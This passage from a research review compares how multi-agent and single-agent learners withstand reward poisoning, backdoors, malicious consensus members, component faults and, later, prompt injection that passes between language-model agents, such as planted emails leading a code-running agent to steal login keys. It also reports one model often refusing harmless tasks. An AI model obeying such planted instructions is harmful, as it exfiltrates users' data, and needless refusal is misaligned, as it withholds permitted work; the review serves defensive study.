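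Wu and colleagues knew of no defence against reward poisoning for offline multi-agent learners. But nobody had tested a single-agent defence on a team and found it less effective, so this doesn't show that teams are harder to defend. Banihashem and colleagues' single-agent defence might transfer, because the successful attack that changes rewards least tends to leave target actions ahead by exactly the margin the attacker requires, whether it targets one learner or several.

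### Attacks during learning

In offline learning, the attacker finishes its work before training starts. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study agents that learn by acting while an attacker sits between them and their environment. The attacker can replace an agent's action before the environment responds, and can alter a reward before the agent receives it. Liu and Lai measure how much the attacker interferes by adding the number of actions replaced to the total change in rewards.

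Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if the attacker's total interference and the number of times the agents depart from the target both grow more slowly than the number of training steps. Over a long run, the agents then follow the target almost all the time, and the attacker hardly ever has to interfere. An attack can meet this standard only if the attacker leaves the agents alone whenever they follow the target.

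An attacker who can only replace actions cannot always meet this standard. In one of Liu and Lai's games, two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. When they choose other actions, it can replace those with joint defection, but the agents then earn 0.1, the same as if they had chosen to defect, and no replacement gives them less. To make defection look better than the alternatives, the attacker would also have to intervene when the agents were already defecting, and it would have to keep doing so for as long as training continued.

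An attack that alters only rewards can also fail if the rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In a two-step game, the attacker again wants both agents always to defect. Defecting in the first step earns 0.2 and usually leads to a state where defecting earns 0.1. If one agent cooperates in the first step, the pair usually reaches a state where defecting earns 0.9. Always defecting earns an agent 0.38 on average. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for cooperating to zero, cooperating first and then defecting earns 0.82 on average.

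These limits also apply to a single learner, as Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, which Liu and Lai cite. The single-agent example works the same way. The target policy stays in a state that gives a reward of 0.25 per step, or 0.5 over two steps. The learner can instead move to a state where the target action gives a reward of 0.6, so it prefers to move even if the attacker removes the whole reward for the move itself.

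The solution is also the same for one learner and for several. Whenever an agent chooses an action other than its target, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of zero. The environment then changes as if every agent had chosen its target action, so deviating brings no later benefit and loses the immediate reward. The target action becomes each agent's best choice whatever the others do, and the attacker does not need to know how the environment works.

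How much the attacker must change in this mixed attack depends on the agents' *regret*, the total reward they lose during learning by not following the best policy. Suppose an agent's regret is at most 1,000 over a million steps and the target action always earns at least 0.5. The agent loses at least 0.5 each time it chooses another action, so it can do so at most 2,000 times. Each time, the attacker changes at most one action and one point of reward, so the total is at most 4,000 for one agent and 16,000 for four such agents.

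| What the attacker can change | One learner (Rangi and colleagues) | Several learners (Liu and Lai) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Fails for some tasks and targets | Fails for some tasks and targets |
| Rewards only, within their normal range | Fails for some tasks and targets | Fails for some tasks and targets |
| Rewards only, without limit | Succeeds | Succeeds, but is easy to detect |
| Actions and rewards | Succeeds, at a cost that grows roughly with the square root of training time | Succeeds, with a cost limit proportional to regret and to the number of agents |

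The limit on attack cost for several learners grows with their number partly because Liu and Lai count changes to each agent's action and reward separately. Replacing a single controller's action counts once, even if that action sets four motors. A controller that chooses among all joint actions may also learn more slowly and depart from the target more often. The two costs are therefore not directly comparable, and a higher cost for the team does not mean that it is safer.

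Attacks that change only actions can still work for some target policies, provided that every state has a joint action that is worse for every agent than the target. When any agent departs from the target, the attacker sometimes substitutes that worse joint action, and does so less often the more agents comply. One agent's compliance lowers the probability of substitution by 25 percentage points when there are two agents, but by only five when there are ten. Each agent therefore has less incentive to comply as the number of agents grows, so Liu and Lai's upper limit on how much tampering this attack needs grows with the cube of that number. Their earlier paper on a single learner, *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also covers only some target policies.

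Liu and Lai tested the attacks on the two-step game over 10 million episodes. Total tampering grew more slowly than the number of episodes under all three attacks when the target was to defect in just one state, but only under the mixed attack when the target was always to defect. They also simulated three can-collecting robots and an attacker that knew only its own reward, which it earned either for helping the first robot or for harming the other two. The attacker spent some episodes exploring to find a good target, and then did nearly as well as one that had known the target from the start.

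### Corrupting a learner through its partner

All of these attackers tamper directly with the training process. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has much less access. It controls only the behaviour of the victim's partner, and the victim learns the best response to that behaviour. The attacker tries to make the victim adopt a target policy while changing the partner's normal behaviour as little as possible. This resembles the adversarial policies that beat trained robots and Go programs, except that here the victim is still learning.

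In their example, the partner and the victim can each play a or b. The victim earns 1 if it matches the partner and 0 if it does not. The victim can also do nothing ("no-op"), which always earns it r, a value between 0 and 1. The partner normally plays a, so the victim learns to play a. The attacker wants the victim to choose no-op, and wants no-op to be better than both a and b by a margin ε.

If the partner plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average from playing a and 1 − p from playing b. The attacker therefore needs r to be at least ε above the larger of p and 1 − p. That larger value is lowest, at 0.5, when the partner plays each action half the time, so the attack is possible only if r ≥ 0.5 + ε. A partner that always plays the same action can never force no-op, since the victim earns 1 by matching it.

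For example, if r is 0.6 and the margin is 0.05, the partner must play a between 45% and 55% of the time. The smallest sufficient change from its normal behaviour is to play b in 45% of rounds, so an attacker who controls the partner in fewer rounds than that cannot succeed. If r is 0.9, playing b in 15% of rounds is enough. If r is 0.4, nothing the partner does will work, but an attacker who could set rewards freely would raise r to 1 + ε.

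The partner is a weaker tool because it cannot reward or punish one of the victim's actions in isolation. Making action a less attractive automatically makes action b more attractive.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack exists is *NP-hard*, so a method that is efficient in every case would also efficiently solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In longer tasks, the partner's policy affects both the victim's rewards and which states the victim visits, and the two effects multiply. The problem becomes easy to solve if the partner cannot influence which state comes next and the victim keeps visiting every state under the target policy.

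By contrast, an attacker with unlimited control of rewards can always succeed. But this compares a restricted attacker with an unrestricted one, so the number of agents is not the only difference. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that single-agent attacks can also be impossible if the attacker can change only the dynamics or must keep rewards within limits. They note that nobody had formally analysed how hard it is to decide whether such attacks exist.

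NP-hardness also gives a particular victim little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases. Mohammadi and colleagues found working attacks in several simulated tasks, including one where the victim manages a warehouse's stock and the attacker controls customer demand. Their search method adjusted the partner's policy in small steps and found attacks that required less total change to that policy than those found by simple alternatives. When the attacker had less influence over the partner, or the victim could settle on a less than optimal policy, attacks required larger changes and the method sometimes found none.

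### One dishonest member of a learning network

An attacker inside the group can have far more influence if the agents share what they learn. In *consensus* learning, each agent sees only its own reward but learns to maximise the team's average reward. It estimates the team's reward and how good each state is. After each update, it sends the parameters of these estimates, but not its rewards, to its neighbours, then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs.

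*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies a malicious agent that sends its parameters to the others but doesn't average theirs into its own. Suppose four honest agents hold the value 0 for some parameter, and a malicious fifth always sends 1. If each honest agent gives equal weight to all five values, its own value rises to 0.2 after one round and 0.36 after two. The gap between the honest agents' value and 1 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after 20 rounds they hold about 0.99.

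Honest agents also keep correcting their estimates with their own rewards, which pulls the estimates away from the malicious agent's value. But standard learning methods make these corrections smaller over time, while the averaging stays as strong as before. Figura and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge to those that fit the malicious agent's reward alone. Every agent then adjusts its policy to serve that agent's goal, as well as the estimates allow.

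The proof assumes exactly one malicious agent, simple linear estimates and a network that is connected on average. The researchers also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents each had to reach their own position on a six-by-six grid without colliding. All five did so after 200 training episodes without an attack, but when one agent was malicious, only that agent reached its position.

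A central learner that averaged all five rewards would be less vulnerable to the same liar. If rewards are between 0 and 1, one false reward can change the average by at most 0.2. Consensus learning gives the liar a new channel of attack, the shared parameters, and its reward eventually becomes the only one that counts.

The weakness comes from the averaging rule, and a better rule can limit it. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura and Lin, 2021) presents a method that keeps honest agents' policies close to a local optimum for their own average reward. It tolerates up to H malicious agents among each honest agent's neighbours, even if those malicious agents send arbitrary values, as long as their behaviour eventually stabilises.

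The network must also be "(2H + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one agent has 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. With one malicious member, five agents who are all linked to one another meet this condition, but four do not. Adding agents can therefore make the network safer if they have enough links and use a suitable rule.

Federated learning, in which separate learners send updates to a central server that combines them, has the same kind of channel. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues (2024) showing that poisoning can exploit how the server combines updates as well as the learning itself.

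### Backdoors planted in training

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and activates later with a trigger. The agent performs normally until the trigger appears. Single agents can have backdoors too. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which develops a defence against backdoors, credits Kiourti and colleagues with creating the first one in a deep reinforcement learning agent, in 2019. They planted it by poisoning a small amount of a single agent's data and adjusting its rewards.

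Other agents provide new ways to deliver the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* describes BackdooRL, a 2021 attack in which an opponent activates the backdoor by making a particular sequence of moves. The attacker doesn't need to alter the victim's camera or sensors to activate it. A moving object could in principle serve as the same trigger, but an opponent can choose when to act.

*BLAST* (2025) presents an attack designed to make a whole cooperating team fail by planting a backdoor in just one agent. The trigger is a pattern of behaviour over time, so no single frame looks unusual. During training, the attack changes the backdoored agent's reward to encourage actions that influence its teammates. The paper reports a high attack success rate with little change in the team's normal performance.

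Whether this makes a team more vulnerable than a single controller depends on how many bad members it takes to cause a failure. Suppose that each trained policy has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others. A robot with one policy has a 2% risk. A robot with four has a risk of about 7.8% if one bad policy is enough to make it fail, but only about 0.23% if it takes two. An attack like BLAST is designed so that one is enough. But if the same supplier trained all four policies, the chances are not independent, and splitting the robot's control may change the risk very little.

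### How the training results bear on the claim

The consensus attack is the strongest evidence here that learning together adds vulnerability, although it applies only to a particular way of learning and has a known remedy. The attack through a learning partner also supports the view that other agents open a new channel for attack, but a partner has less power over the victim than someone who can edit its rewards. Backdoors are evidence of added vulnerability only where one corrupted agent can defeat the others.

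The limits on altering rewards or actions apply equally to a single learner, so they are evidence against a weakness specific to multi-agent training. Poisoning recorded rewards can require larger or smaller changes for several agents than for one, depending on the game and on whether the agents share a goal.

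## What happens when one controller and several controllers do the same task?

Most attacks on teams have not been tested on a comparable single controller, but a few researchers have run the same machine with one controller and with several, then damaged it. Their results conflict. A wheeled robot with an arm coped best when its base and arm had separate controllers that each saw only local information. A simulated crawler coped better when one or two controllers ran its whole body. These tests used broken parts and random noise, so they do not show which arrangement would better withstand an attacker looking for the worst possible fault.

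### A robot whose arm stops working

Zhao and colleagues gave a wheeled base carrying a robot arm the task of bringing the arm's tip to a chosen point. They trained three controllers in simulation with PPO:

- a single policy that received every reading and commanded both the base and the arm
- a pair of policies, one for the base and one for the arm, that each received every reading
- a similar pair in which each policy received only local information

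The researchers tested the controllers without further training. They used three target points on the real robot, and ran ten slightly varied tests for each point in another simulator. In some tests they disabled the arm, so only the base could bring the tip closer to the target. In others they also started the arm in a position it never took during training.

| Controller | Arm working | Arm disabled | Arm disabled and out of position |
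|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, full view | Reached the targets, and came closest on the real robot | Did fairly well | Failed in some trials |
| Two policies, full view | Reached the targets | Failed to settle near them | Did not succeed reliably |
| Two policies, local view | Reached the targets | Came closest | Succeeded consistently |

Splitting control between two policies without changing their observations made the robot less robust. Restricting each policy's observations then made it more robust than it had been under a single policy. The last controller's advantage therefore came from its restricted observations rather than from the split alone.

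If the equivalence between single-agent and multi-agent policy gradients had carried over to PPO, the pair of controllers with a full view should have learned as well as the single controller. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pair did worse because two networks that each take in the full state need more training data. The difference could also be due to chance, since they do not report training each kind of controller more than once.

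In *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) let training decide which parts of a robot should influence one another. Each limb's policy receives that limb's readings, the robot's tilt and a clock signal. At first, each policy can send commands to every motor, and the robot adds the commands together. A small penalty discourages commands to other limbs. After training, the researchers delete any link between limbs that is weaker than 4% of the receiving limb's control over its own motors.

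In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, a humanoid, and a four-legged robot with an arm, noisy motor readings and stuck motors disturbed the method's policies less than centralised ones. The links that mattered for walking remained, so the robots gained this protection without losing useful coordination.

A single policy can also learn to depend on a sensor reading it does not need. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) reports that policies trained with SAC, a common single-agent algorithm, quickly got worse when one sensor on a simulated walking robot became noisy or got stuck at a constant value. Training with noise on that sensor reduced the damage, and a controller that used no sensors could still make the robot walk. The weakness therefore came partly from what the policies had learned to rely on, which better training can change.

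### How far a distant disturbance can spread

The network model of Zhao and colleagues gives a mathematical reason to expect local control to be robust. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's state, and only neighbours affect one another directly, so a disturbance travels at most one link per step.

Take an agent more than κ links away from the disturbance. Up to step κ, it behaves exactly as it would have done anyway, so it can lose only the rewards that come later. If it earns at most r̄ per step and the discount factor is γ, its greatest possible loss is:

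r̄·γ^(κ+1) + r̄·γ^(κ+2) + … = r̄·γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)

If r̄ is 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent's return is at most 10. A disturbance five links away can reduce that return by at most 5.9, and one 20 links away by at most 1.2. The argument doesn't hold if every policy takes the whole machine's state as input, because a disturbance can then change every agent's action one step later.

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the team's average return, but it does not hold for that average. The last step of their proof applies the distant agent's limit to every agent, including those next to the disturbance. Suppose 100 agents stand in a row, do not affect one another and each earn 1 per step. A disturbance then permanently stops the first agent from earning. That agent's return falls by 10, so the team's average falls by 0.1. The theorem, applied from the position of the last agent in the row, would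 allow a fall of less than 0.003. The limit does protect distant agents, but the team can still lose all the work done near the disturbance.

The bound also has little bearing on the robot in the trials. The base and the arm are direct neighbours, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a disturbance in the arm could reduce the base's return by up to 99% of its maximum. The bound covers only a single change at the start, but a disabled arm stays disabled. It also assumes that each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, but the distance from the arm's tip to the target depends on both parts. The trials therefore support local control independently of the theorem, which does not explain their results.

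### A crawler that does better with central control

In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) simulated a crawler made of a row of suckers joined by springs, loosely based on an octopus's arm. A wave of contraction runs along the body from tail to head, and the crawler moves forward only if its suckers grip the ground at the right moments. The controllers can sense whether a spring is compressed or stretched, but not by how much.

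In the most distributed version, each of the 12 suckers has its own controller, which senses only the springs next to that sucker. In the most centralised version, one controller senses all 11 springs and sets all 12 suckers. An intermediate version has two controllers with six suckers each. In every version, the controllers earn the same reward, which depends on the speed of the whole body.

When nothing was broken, the single controller was about 17% faster than 12 separate controllers and about 30% faster than 12 controllers sharing one policy. The researchers then made one randomly chosen sucker grip or let go at random at each step, while the others followed their learned policies. This reduced the speed of the crawlers with a single controller by less than 10%, and that of the crawlers with 12 controllers by about 20%. If the crawler with 12 separate controllers starts at a speed of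 100, it falls to about 80, while the single-controller crawler starts at about 117 and stays above 105.

Gagliardi and Seminara suggest that central control is more tolerant because it responds to the pattern of springs across the whole body. A controller that senses two springs cannot directly detect that a distant sucker has failed.

The version with two controllers was almost as fast as the single controller, and it coped best when the head, the most important sucker, failed throughout. It lost less than 20% of its speed, compared with 60% for the fully distributed crawler, so robustness did not simply fall as the number of controllers rose. It was also much easier to train than the single controller, because each of its two controllers learns a table of about 2,000 values instead of about 8 million.

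Controllers with fewer suckers also sense fewer springs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Testing 12 controllers that each sense all 11 springs would separate them. Each controller would need a table of only 4,096 values, though learning might be less stable because all 12 would be changing at the same time.

### Comparisons that leave out the fault

Other studies compare the two kinds of control on undamaged machines, and they also disagree. In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (2020), a six-legged robot on flat ground walked about 20% faster with a controller for each leg than with one central controller. In *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019), Ackermann, Osa and colleagues divided a simulated four-legged robot between two agents, each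 with a partial view of the other's legs. A single agent with a full view eventually did better, but it took a long time to overtake them.

*Hierarchical Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for a Simulated Four-Legged Agent* (Zai El Amri, Hermes and Schilling, 2022) compares using one policy with using four to control a robot with two motors in each leg. It also includes two-level controllers, in which a slower policy guides the policies that move the legs. The paper tests all the designs on flat, slightly uneven and bumpy ground, and reports that dividing the two-level controllers made them more robust in unfamiliar environments.

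However, the rewards in that study differed slightly between the two setups. The formula divides the reward for speed by the number of controllers but doesn't divide the bonus for reaching the target, so the bonus counted four times as much relative to speed when each leg had its own policy. In addition, bumpy ground disturbs every leg, so it tests something different from a fault in one part.

*FACMAC* (2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks that divide the joints of standard simulated robots among several agents. The original single-agent versions still exist, so researchers could damage the same joint or sensor under both kinds of control.

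*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a comparison, using simulated robot hands that play the piano. Four hands played the same difficult piece, controlled by one policy, by two agents with two hands each, or by four agents with one hand each. Performance improved with more controllers. The single policy, trained with PPO, did markedly worse than all five multi-agent methods.

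Part of this difference may come from the training reward. The agents lost points whenever different agents' hands touched. A single controller could not incur that penalty, so its reward did less to discourage contact between its hands.

Xu and colleagues then added random errors to the readings of the hands and the piano keys. On this piece, they did so only for the two-agent version of IPPO, a method in which each agent learns independently with PPO. They scored the playing with F1, which here combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed. F1 fell from about 0.29 to 0.15 while the reward hardly changed, so a test that recorded only reward would have missed most of the damage.

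They also tested single PPO policies with noise, but on other pieces and with two or three hands. A direct comparison would still require testing one policy with the same four hands, piece, and noise. The result would need to be interpreted carefully, because the single policy played worse to begin with and so had less accuracy to lose.

### Why the results disagree

One likely reason is that only the crawler's fault resembled what its controllers had met in training. When the robot's arm started out of position, any policy that received the arm's readings had to act on input unlike anything in its training, while a base policy with only local information could carry on much as before. The crawler's readings stayed accurate, and its controllers had already practised with suckers that gripped at the wrong moment, because they chose their actions at random 90% of the time at the start of training.

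If this explanation is right, a wide view helps with faults that resemble something in training but can make other faults worse. Neither study tested this, which could be done by, for example, disabling the arm during some training runs.

The machines also differ in how much their parts depend on one another. The base can drive towards the target without the arm's help, but the suckers must work together to follow the wave. Guo and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who can walk naturally with a broken arm but not with a broken leg. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that agents controlling neighbouring joints of a robot affect each other more strongly than agents in simpler simulations, and that independent learners struggled as a result.

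The piano results fit this pattern. When Xu and colleagues let two agents share 52 keys without widening their views, four of the five multi-agent methods did much worse. When they widened the views and kept the keys separate, performance generally stayed the same or improved. A narrow view that limits the spread of faults can therefore reduce performance when nothing is broken.

Which design copes better also depends on the kind of fault. In the invented example of the four-legged robot, separate leg policies coped better than a central policy with a false sensor reading, but worse with jammed motors. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Guo and colleagues found that limiting the influence between limbs also helped with stuck motors. A central policy can detect a stuck motor without having learned how to respond to it.

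### Random faults and chosen ones

Errors chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random errors of the same size, as Zhou and Liu's StarCraft attacks showed. A machine that tolerates random faults well may therefore still be easy to attack.

The crawler results suggest how much the choice of target matters. In both fault tests, one sucker malfunctioned at each step. The distributed crawler lost about 20% of its speed when the fault moved to a random sucker each time, and 60% when it stayed at the head. The version with two controllers lost under 10% and under 20%, respectively. Targeting the most important sucker therefore widened the gap between the two designs from a little over 10 percentage points to more than 40.

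An attacker who also chose when each sucker gripped might reverse the ranking. In normal crawling, the single controller encounters only 26 of the 2,048 possible patterns of compressed and stretched springs. Random faults push it into other patterns, but an attacker could steer it towards those where its learned response is worst. A controller for one sucker has at most four patterns to learn, so an attacker has fewer unfamiliar situations to exploit. The attacker could still disrupt the timing between suckers, however. To find out which design is weaker, researchers would need to train a separate attacker against each.

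## Do groups of language-model agents have weaknesses that one such agent lacks?

Groups of language-model agents have at least one weakness that a single agent lacks. An agent may follow a stranger's instructions because they arrive in a message from a teammate. Researchers have proved that a defence which protects one agent can fail to remove this weakness in a group. They know much less about how often attackers would succeed against a group compared with a single agent doing the same work. The largest measured difference comes from an experiment that changed several things at once, and at least one recent model resisted every attack in a standard test.

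### How planted text passes from one agent to another

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox search or a program that sends messages. The model writes a request to use a tool, and software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. In a common multi-agent design, the user talks only to an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the job among specialised *sub-agents* and combines their answers. The orchestrator calls a sub-agent much as it would call a tool, and the sub-agent treats the orchestrator's message as a request from its user.

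Prompt injection is *indirect* if the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or database that an agent later reads. Language-model agents exchange ordinary text, whereas trained robot teams often exchange lists of numbers. A model has no reliable way to tell instructions from information, so an instruction that one agent reads in a document can end up in its message to another.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents: an orchestrator, a sub-agent that reads a database and another that sends messages. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator collected the records, summarised them and passed the summary to the sending agent, which delivered it to Julie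 and also emailed it to the outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same steps as they would have without the attack.

### A guarantee for one agent that fails for two

All three agents used a defence called CaMeL, which splits an agent into two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. The second model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. Text planted in that material can change the wording of a summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

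This protection failed because the sending agent's planner treated the orchestrator's message, which contained the summary, as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. A person could create the same weakness in a single agent by pasting a web page into a request, but an orchestrator routinely passes on such text.

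They also prove that a group of agents has this gap whenever one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data, assuming a user can ask any agent to call any of its tools and pass the result on. If that agent has a sub-agent, a user can ask it to read the data and then give the sub-agent an instruction based on it. If it has only a parent, the parent can request the data and then call the same agent again with an instruction that includes it. In both cases, a planner reads untrusted text as a request. The proof shows that each such group has at least one request that opens the gap, but not that most requests do.

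One repair splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and data, which it cannot. Software stops the sender from putting tool output in the instruction. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the repair lowered it by only another 3.2.

To measure how much the gap matters, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection on single agents. AgentDojo has 97 everyday tasks in four settings (office work, banking, team chat and travel) and 35 attacker goals. MultiAgentDojo keeps the tasks and tools but divides the tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 attacks per model.

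| Model | Ordinary tasks completed by one agent | Ordinary tasks completed by the group | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, each agent protected separately | Attack success, messages protected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 87% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 69% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 78% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 76% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
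| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23% | 28% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 71% | 72% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent was protected separately, about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all of them crossed a boundary between agents. This is a defence gap, because CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to the group. The gap was small in this test, but the attackers' goals came from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who targeted the boundary, as in the example with Julie, might succeed far more often.

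GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which is evidence against a large added weakness in groups that use the newest models. The researchers calculate that the true success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.4%, but the attacks reuse only 35 goals, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes. The researchers also caution that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might succeed. In a large public competition that they cite, people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model.

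A model can also have a low attack rate because it is less capable or refuses too many requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's task. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks.

The two benchmarks share their tasks and tools, so Peters-Gill and colleagues could compare one agent with a group on ordinary work. They found almost no difference. They did not make the same comparison under attack, so their results don't show whether a group loses more than a single agent. GPT-4.1 might have followed 36% of the planted instructions, or more, if it had been working alone.

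A separate test used CaMeL against an earlier attack in which planted text makes a database agent open private records. Protecting each agent separately stopped the attack in all five trials. An attack that works one time in four could easily fail five times in a row, but CaMeL's design also gives reason to expect this result. An attack on a group may therefore depend entirely on hijacking one agent, in which case a single-agent defence is enough.

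### One mailbox, one agent or several

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, attacked a single agent and a group of agents. They used real emails from the energy company Enron and wrote ten questions about topics in one employee's mailbox. For each question, they planted one malicious email designed to make the system run a program that would steal the user's secret login keys.

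The single agent could search the mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run code. In the group, an orchestrator delegated these jobs to specialist agents, including one that wrote code and one that ran it. The researchers also varied how the planted text reached the agents, either supplying it directly or using methods that push the email containing it up the search results. Each percentage below covers 50 runs (ten questions, five times each).

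| How the planted text reached the agents | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, group | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | GPT-4o-mini, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied directly | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Older search method | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| New search method | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Both methods | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

Every attack was more effective against the group than against the single agent. GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4o-mini when each worked alone, but in the group it was never safer, and it was much less safe under the last two attacks. A buyer who tested the models only as single agents would have chosen the wrong one for a group. The search found the planted email every time in both arrangements, so retrieval does not explain the difference.

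Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate. That agent never saw the malicious email or the user's question, which a single agent would have seen along with the code, so it could not notice that a request for a summary had turned into a program that copies keys.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers rewrote the planted text for the group, following a template from earlier work on attacking such groups, so the single agent received different text. They also used different software for the two arrangements. The group included an agent whose main job was to run code, and its standing instructions may have made it more likely to do so. To separate these causes, someone would have to give both arrangements the same text, then show the code-running agent the whole history and see whether it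 still ran the program.

The results also come from only one mailbox and two models released in 2024. GPT-5.5's result on MultiAgentDojo suggests that these rates may not hold for newer models.

### Attacks in two halves

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a phrase in the user's request and wording hidden in the standing instructions of one sub-agent, which might come from an outside supplier. The attack should work only if the system sends the part of the request containing the phrase to that sub-agent. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag either half.

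The main tests used three small open models in three layouts: sub-agents around a central orchestrator, a chain and a branching network. Averaged across the layouts, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of runs before the researchers tuned it and 60% to 65% afterward. For each model, the tuned attack always worked in at least one layout but worked only 30% or 40% of the time in another. Tuning also made the attack much harder for standard filters to detect.

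These figures provide little evidence about real harm, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the sub-agent printed an agreed marker word. They ran only 50 episodes per configuration and used a formula to decide which agent received each part of the request. The tuning could raise the chance that the right part reached the tampered agent, even though under the threat model the attacker does not change how the system routes requests. The halves were also not always harmless alone. In some configurations, the hidden wording by itself produced the marker in 40% or 50% of episodes.

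Arif and colleagues did not test a single agent for comparison, and it is not obvious whether a group would be more or less vulnerable to this attack. The attack takes effect when one agent reads both halves in the same prompt. A single agent that had the same tampered instructions and handled the whole request would always read both halves together. If several agents divide the request, the halves may never reach the same agent, and the attack would then fail. A group does give an attacker more suppliers to infiltrate, but Arif and colleagues measured a different weakness.

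### Are messages a worse channel than tools?

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a group of six agents that analyses financial documents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each kind and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack enters | Success with no added defence | With signed messages | With filters around each agent |
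|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 19% | 19% | 8.4% |
| Results from tools | 43% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the work | 28% | 18% | 22% |

Paul and Nandy point out that messages between agents create an attack surface that a single model does not have. In the system they studied, however, the most successful attacks came through tools, which a single agent also uses.

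The gap between 43% and 31% may understate the difference. In at least one of the message attacks, an agent that the attacker has already compromised sends the harmful instruction. If 31% is the success rate for that step alone, an attacker who starts with a document must also compromise the agent first. If the two steps were independent, both would succeed about 13% of the time.

The percentages are also biased upwards, because Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three models for each attack. All three models date from 2024, and the attack texts did not adapt to the defences. Paul and Nandy did not test a single agent, but they cite an earlier benchmark of 1,054 cases, where indirect injection succeeded against GPT-4 24% of the time. That is well below 43%, but the benchmark used different tasks and attack texts.

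A signature proves who sent a message, but an agent that has followed planted instructions would sign its output as usual. It is unclear why signing stopped so many message attacks, unless the record of each message's origin, which travels with the signature, stopped most of them. It is also unclear why the filters had no effect on message attacks, since they checked every message entering or leaving an agent.

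*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, cited earlier for its broad claim about new classes of attack, also reports some small tests. In a group chat, the researchers tried to make an agent reveal a secret and mostly failed. The agent revealed it once, and the other two agents did not repeat it. In a group with an orchestrator, a single request for a secret failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five. Because there were so few runs and no matching test on one agent, these results are weak evidence for or against weaknesses specific to groups.

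In a larger test in the same paper, the researchers generated 106 requests to book flights and had an orchestrator choose between two agents with descriptions of similar length. It chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time, so an attacker could get a malicious agent chosen by describing it favorably. A single agent that picks tools by their descriptions has a similar weakness. In Paul and Nandy's tests, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time.

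### Extra agents as guards

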